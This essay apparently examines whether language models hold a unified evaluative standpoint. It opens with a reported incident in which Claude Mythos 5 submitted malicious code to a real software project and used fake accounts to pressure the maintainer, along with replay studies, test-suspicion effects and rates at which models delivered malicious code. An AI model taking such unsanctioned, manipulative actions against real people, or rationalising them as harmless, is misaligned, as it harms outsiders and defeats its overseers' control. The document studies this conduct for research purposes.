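A model's behaviour on a long task can differ sharply from what it says about the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

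The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

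After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But whenever it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25, so the prohibition changed the model's behavior far more than the facts that would justify it.

Five of the other six models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked when they answered that the attack was harmful. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude models.

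### Why words and conduct came apart

One explanation is that the models preferred finishing the task to avoiding the harm. Another is that they never considered the harm until someone asked, because a long technical task may not raise the issue as a direct question does. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

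Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third possibility for Mythos 5, which they call motivated reasoning. The model often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use those too. If this is right, the model may have had the same values in both settings but different beliefs about the facts.

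The researchers stress that all the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person, and bad arguments are easier to spot when their conclusion is false. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did, and that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence. Betley and colleagues saw something similar when models adjusted their estimates of giraffe spots to help a good cause.

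The case also shows a limit of studying ordinary conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, "harm prevention" appeared when Claude resisted a user who wanted something harmful. Here there was no harmful request to resist, because the model itself chose the attack as a means to an end.

### Better values or better guesses about the test?

The institute then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

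| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
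| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have got its score by objecting to the attack. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same priorities might not stop. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning described the results as fabricated.

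The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Comparing runs in which a model did and did not suspect a test would help, but this is not possible for Opus 5.5 because it never attempted delivery.

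## What these measurements can show about a unified evaluative standpoint

When researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 about the attack on the software project, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it carried out the attack. If a single agent held both the judgment and the plan, that agent was at fault by its own standards, like a person who condemns theft and then steals. If nothing connected the answer to the plan, they were just two conflicting pieces of text, and no agent was at fault in this way. To decide which description is right, we need to know what connects a single agent's judgments and what evidence would reveal that connection.

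### How one judgment can show another to be mistaken

*What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street, 2010) defines constructivism by the standpoint from which an agent makes practical judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that any creature that takes some things to be better than others, or to give reasons for others, has such a standpoint. Street's description covers only what valuing involves, without assuming that the creature values anything in particular.

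On Street's view, valuing partly involves a link between ends and means: an agent has a reason to take the necessary means to her end even if she doesn't know they are necessary. This is why Ann, the grass-counter, is mistaken about the calculator. Judgments can also exclude each other. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, quotes Street's claim that nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that a fact both is and is not a reason to do something.

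On Street's view, a standpoint can contain any number of contradictions, as long as the agent doesn't see them clearly and accept them anyway. Suppose someone claims to have a conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way, but insists on having no reason at all to board a plane. Street thinks that this person has not really made the judgment about Rome. Someone who hasn't realised that flying is the only way has made an ordinary mistake. We therefore learn little about whether a model has a unified standpoint by counting the cycles in its answers, unless we also know how it responds when it sees them.

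Street also needs a way to settle conflicts between judgments. In an example from *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Beth judges that she should eat the chili in front of her and that she should live a long, healthy life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the judgment about her life because it is more deeply Beth's, meaning that she holds it more strongly and it is more central among her judgments. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this rule does not follow from the idea of valuing something alone, since it assumes that an agent's deepest judgments determine what she has reason to do. The rule is still useful for research on models because it predicts that when two judgments conflict, the one with more support from the other judgments should usually survive.

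Sometimes neither of two conflicting judgments is deeper than the other. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges both that they ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that they ought to have the salad and not the soup. On Street's view these are not genuine judgments, which seems to leave the diner with no reason to choose either, although both are good lunches. This result is a problem for the theory, but the case also shows that an agent can be confused about lunch and still have a clear outlook on everything else.

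A unified evaluative standpoint can contain dilemmas and unnoticed contradictions, which a utility function rules out. It also requires the agent's preferences to be connected in a way that a utility function does not. A list of 500 outcomes in order of preference contains no contradiction, but nothing in the list explains why the tenth outcome should move if the agent changed its mind about the third.

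### Fitting a utility function does not reveal what produces the choices

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the existence of such a function does not tell us what is in the agent's mind. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

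Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his own preferences between actions unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem takes only preferences as its input, so it assigns him the same utilities as before the injury, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

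Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem does not rule out such a complete difference between desires and preferences. Ruling it out would take a further psychological claim, which needs its own evidence. In ordinary life, desires and preferences do differ a little. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. A utility function fitted to that choice would assign a strange value, when the cause is fear. Similarly, a utility function fitted to Mythos 5's conduct would assign a low value to the maintainer's interests, even if the cause was a convenient belief that the maintainer was simulated.

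Another explanation is that language models repeat an ordering of preferences learned from human writing. Their answers would be mostly transitive because the ordering they copied is, and models trained on much of the same text would agree with each other. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found would therefore support a unified standpoint only if the models agreed more than their shared training text could explain.

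Where the ordering came from doesn't settle the matter, though. Children also learn from other people what is better and worse. A person brought up on proverbs has values of their own once they can apply a proverb to a case it doesn't mention and notice when two proverbs conflict.

If a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases, it is probably not reciting a stored ranking. Mythos Preview's preference for inventing languages passed a test of this, while many models failed one on the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues. The case that a model has values is stronger still if it also represents value internally and its preferences control its behavior, but there is good evidence of such control only for advice and refusals.

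Even a model that passed all of these tests might lack a standpoint, because a standpoint needs judgments that can support or count against each other, and a model could pass without any. A thermostat, for example, responds correctly to temperatures that are new to it, represents the temperature internally and controls the boiler, but it has no judgments that could count against setting it to 20 degrees.

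*Rational preference* (1996) points out that decision theorists disagree about what "utility" and "preference" mean. Some people think that having values is just choosing as if one had them. On that view, Holmes still values Adler's safety, whatever the blow did. But Meacham and Weisberg note that even someone who doubts that utilities are real has to justify ascribing them by ordinary empirical research. A few thousand forced choices are a small part of a model's behaviour, which also includes how it responds to its own contradictions.

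### When opposite choices contradict each other

The argument from incoherence to the absence of a standpoint has a gap too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, and not when the alternative is Rome. If we count these as two different options, the preferences form a single order, from best to worst:

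home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

But the same move would remove any cycle, so no preferences could violate transitivity. Broome suggests two remedies. We could treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow every distinction, but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference gives a reason to prefer one. Either way, the tester needs facts about which preferences are rational regardless of what the agent wants. Followers of Hume deny that there are such facts, so they can't easily accept these remedies. Neither can Street, whose theory starts from what the agent values.

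Dreier's alternative, which Mamou also describes, is to find out what Maurice cares about. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care how the trip compares with staying at home, his preferences are irrational after all. To check, we could ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative is Rome. He could never actually face that choice, but his explanation implies that he would prefer to stay at home.

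Mamou shows that this check can go wrong. Mauricette has the same three preferences for a different reason. Her country has a historical rivalry with Italy, and she feels homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but her story doesn't imply that she would rather stay at home than go mountaineering in the imaginary comparison. So a single hypothetical question is not enough. The tester has to learn which feature matters to this agent and then test that feature.

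When writing a school essay, a model might choose preventing an AI system from copying itself over averting one death, then choose the reverse when writing a Reddit post. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* differed in roughly this way. The choices contradict each other if the model faces the same two options in both settings, but not if the setting is part of each option, which makes four different options.

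The audience matters if the model was deciding what to argue, but not if it was deciding which event would be better. The prompts asked which option the model preferred but also told it to work through the choice as part of the writing task, so it could have been doing either.

A researcher could put Dreier's question to the model outside both tasks by asking whether the kind of text affects which event is better. If the model answers no, the two choices conflict by its own standard. If it answers yes, it should be able to name the relevant feature, and that feature should predict other choices.

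In Amartya Sen's example, a polite guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, with the host getting whichever is left, the guest takes the small one. Politeness explains the apparent cycle, and it also predicts that the guest will take the big apple if the host has already eaten. Similarly, if a model claims that schoolwork calls for more attention to long-term risks, it should also choose C in exam answers and class debates. If it does not, describing the options more finely has only relabeled the inconsistency without explaining it.

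### Noise, several outlooks or none

Suppose that a conflict survives these checks. The model may have one set of values and express it noisily, where noise includes fixed biases such as favouring the first option. It may have several sets of values and use a different one in each context. Or it may have no values at all and produce whatever answer the wording makes likely. These explanations make different predictions:

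| | One set plus noise | Several sets | No values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which choices reverse? | Mostly close ones | Some lopsided ones too, when the context changes | Any, after changes of wording that have nothing to do with the stakes |
| Do related preferences shift together? | Only by chance | Yes | Only if their wording is similar |
| Do preferences extend to new cases? | Yes, in every context | Yes, within each context | Rarely |
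| What does an average over contexts show? | The one set of values | A blend that may match none of the sets | Mostly the researcher's choice of prompts |

The row about related preferences is probably the most useful. If a model has an outlook for schoolwork that gives more weight to AI risks, it should place a higher value on both preventing an AI system from copying itself and preventing one from acquiring weapons when the task is an essay. Noise could raise one value and lower the other.

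Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise does not explain the failures on their ladders, because the failures clustered in certain topics. Reasoning also helped unevenly, raising GPT-5.4's score from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species but only from 7 to 10 per cent on the single ladder about religion. They infer that reasoning brings out an existing order but does not create one where it is missing. But a single set of values with noise would also produce clusters, because choices reverse most often when the options are close in value, and a model might value many religious outcomes about equally. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare topics in which the model's preferences are equally strong.

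In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham borrows Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials and flip under different conditions. After trying to extract utility functions from models, Nottingham now thinks it is more helpful to describe a model as a system that moves from state to state with certain probabilities. That description could be accurate whether or not the system has values. A chess player, for example, still wants to win even if we can list the probability of every move they might make in every position. Randomness is also compatible with utility functions, since the Thurstonian model allows for it. The important question is whether the probabilities follow the same priorities from one state to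 the next.

A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values, as Chawla and colleagues' results for city populations showed. Different explanations may also apply to different preferences within one model. A preference for peace over war looks like a single value with very little noise, while a ranking of lives by region that changes with the writing task is consistent with the model having several outlooks or none.

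Having several sets of values is not necessarily a defect. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and others that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. One standpoint could contain them all if the model also had a view about when each applies. A barrister, for example, can argue for one client and against a similar one on the same day, and explain why the job requires it. A model that switched between sets of values without such a view would have several small standpoints instead of a unified one.

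### Whose judgments are they?

Street holds that a person's own judgments set the standard for that person's reasons. If one traveller thinks "I should go to Rome" and another thinks "I should stay at home", they don't contradict each other. Two answers are therefore inconsistent only if the same agent gave both. It is usually obvious which person gave an answer, but with a language model the agent could be the weights, the persona or the model in a single conversation, and the choice affects whether two answers count as inconsistent.

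Mazeika and colleagues used one set of weights to simulate both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and the two simulations' utilities had little in common. Each simulated politician may be consistent, but the weights are badly incoherent if we treat them as one agent. A persona can also lack a unified standpoint. If the Assistant ranks honesty above kindness in one conversation and the reverse in another, and reasons carefully from its ranking each time, it has a standpoint within each conversation but no overall standpoint on how the two values compare.

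Mazeika and colleagues sampled each forced choice in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its earlier choices when it made a new one. The order they found is a disposition that appears across many conversations, which is evidence about the persona and perhaps about the weights. It cannot show that the model ever relates one judgment to another in a single train of thought.

Pooling answers can also create an order that appears in none of the separate sets, as it did with Gemini's moral rankings. No plausible agent holds such an order, because it doesn't guide the model's answers in any conversation.

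Researchers can just as easily divide a model too finely. Ajayi and colleagues mention the idea that someone whose values change radically has become, in a meaningful sense, a different person. If researchers assigned every out-of-character answer to a new persona, each persona would be coherent by definition. This is Broome's problem applied to agents instead of options. Researchers can avoid it by defining the unit before they see any answers, for example as a particular set of weights with fixed instructions over conversations of a given length.

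The right unit also depends on the purpose. Checking whether tomorrow's advice will match today's requires measuring the persona over many conversations. A single conversation is the better place to start when testing whether anything is reasoning from its values, because one stated judgment can affect the next within it. The persona would be the right unit for both purposes if the same contradiction were resolved in the same way in separate conversations.

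### Showing a model its own contradiction

That suggests a more direct test than counting cycles. In a new conversation, researchers could show both choices to the model that chose C in the essay and D in the Reddit post, tell it that it made both, and ask whether they fit together. If the model has a standpoint, and the kind of text makes no difference by its own standards, its answer should identify the conflict.

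A sycophantic model might admit to a contradiction just because someone asked, so some of the pairs should only look contradictory, like the polite guest's choices between apples. If a model admits to a contradiction in those pairs too, it is just agreeing with the questioner.

The model should then revise one of the choices on grounds it already accepts, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) describes a surgeon who has spent a lifetime learning to heal people and is then offered a large sum to botch an operation. The surgeon could become consistent by refusing, or by taking the money and abandoning the values behind that career. On this theory, the main reason to refuse is that accepting would overturn far more of the surgeon's other judgments than refusing would. Street also allows the agent to appeal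 to a view about how the values trade off, or to accept that the dilemma has no solution.

Researchers should therefore measure the model's related judgments in advance and use them to predict which choice it will give up. If it firmly holds that the kind of text doesn't change the value of a life, and it puts lives first in most other settings, it should give up the essay choice. Swapping the order of the two choices, or hinting that the user prefers one, should not change which one it gives up.

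Finally, the revision should last. After a change of subject, the researchers would offer new choices that raise the same issue, such as a news article about a different danger and a different group of people. Because the weights stay the same, the revision can't carry over to a new conversation unless someone records it in the prompt or trains the model on it. But the researchers can present the original conflict to fifty fresh copies of the model. If 46 of them give up the essay choice for the same reason, the persona plausibly has a standpoint. An even split would suggest that any standpoint is specific to the single conversation.

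This test would also help distinguish the three explanations of instability. A model with one noisy set of values should treat one choice as a mistake and return to the same ranking wherever the discussion takes place. A model with several sets of values should favor the essay choice if the discussion is part of an essay, and the other choice if it is on Reddit. If a model has no values, its revision should depend on hints, wording and order.

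Some existing experiments include parts of this test. Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own stated rankings of values and tested whether the models applied them, which few did. But the researchers did not show the models a contradiction.

In the replay of Mythos 5's attack, the model was asked for a verdict in some runs and continued the task in others, so it did not have to reconcile the two. Inserting the verdict into the record before letting the model continue would come close to testing whether it repairs the conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at recognizing a conflict, although nobody had pointed it out. It lowered its estimate of giraffe spots to help a good cause while insisting that it was being honest.

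Mythos Preview is a more encouraging example. When it questioned how much its own endorsement of its constitution was worth, it used one judgment to criticise another, much as Street's account requires. But it endorsed the constitution in every trial, so it doesn't seem to have revised anything as a result.

A model could pass the whole test by repeating a pattern learned from human writing, which is full of people who admit to a contradiction and resolve it. That explanation becomes less likely if the revision holds in unfamiliar cases and affects what the model does as well as what it says. Failure is ambiguous too, because people often keep smoking after seeing that they ought to stop, and we don't conclude that they have no values. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using scores on their ladders as a training reward. That might remove one kind of contradiction without making the model better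 at repairing others, so the test should use conflicts that the training did not cover.

### The case for a standpoint in present models, and the case against

The best case for a standpoint relies on Street's modest requirements, which allow unnoticed contradictions and occasional dilemmas. The Assistant's broad preferences persist across formats and writing tasks, and they predict its answers to open questions and its advice about donations. They also predict when it refuses to advise. This is hard to explain as repetition of human opinion, because people's opinions about charities do not imply that an assistant should decline more often to discuss the bad ones. Training on one kind of misconduct changes many other kinds of conduct, so the model's dispositions are evidently connected. Newer models also give stable judgments on moral dilemmas when they can answer in their own words.

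The sceptic can accept all of this and still object that connected dispositions need not be connected judgments. A network could associate insecure code with malice without treating either as a reason for or against the other. The evidence is weaker where we should expect to see a unified standpoint. Models do not work harder for the outcomes they rank highest. The consideration a model names as most important is often not the one that best predicts its choice, and an agent that is wrong about its own reasons is poorly placed to use them to correct its judgments. Mythos 5 also carried out an attack despite being given evidence that would lead it to call the attack harmful.

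Street requires that one judgment correct another, and on this point the sceptic has the better argument so far. The evidence for a standpoint is mainly patterns that an agent without one could also produce, and there is little more than a few remarks to show actual correction. But the sceptic's evidence comes from particular models in particular tasks, and it doesn't show that no model has a standpoint. Claude Opus 5.5 called the same attack harmful and did not carry it out, as one would expect if its judgment governed its conduct, although it may have stopped because it suspected a test.
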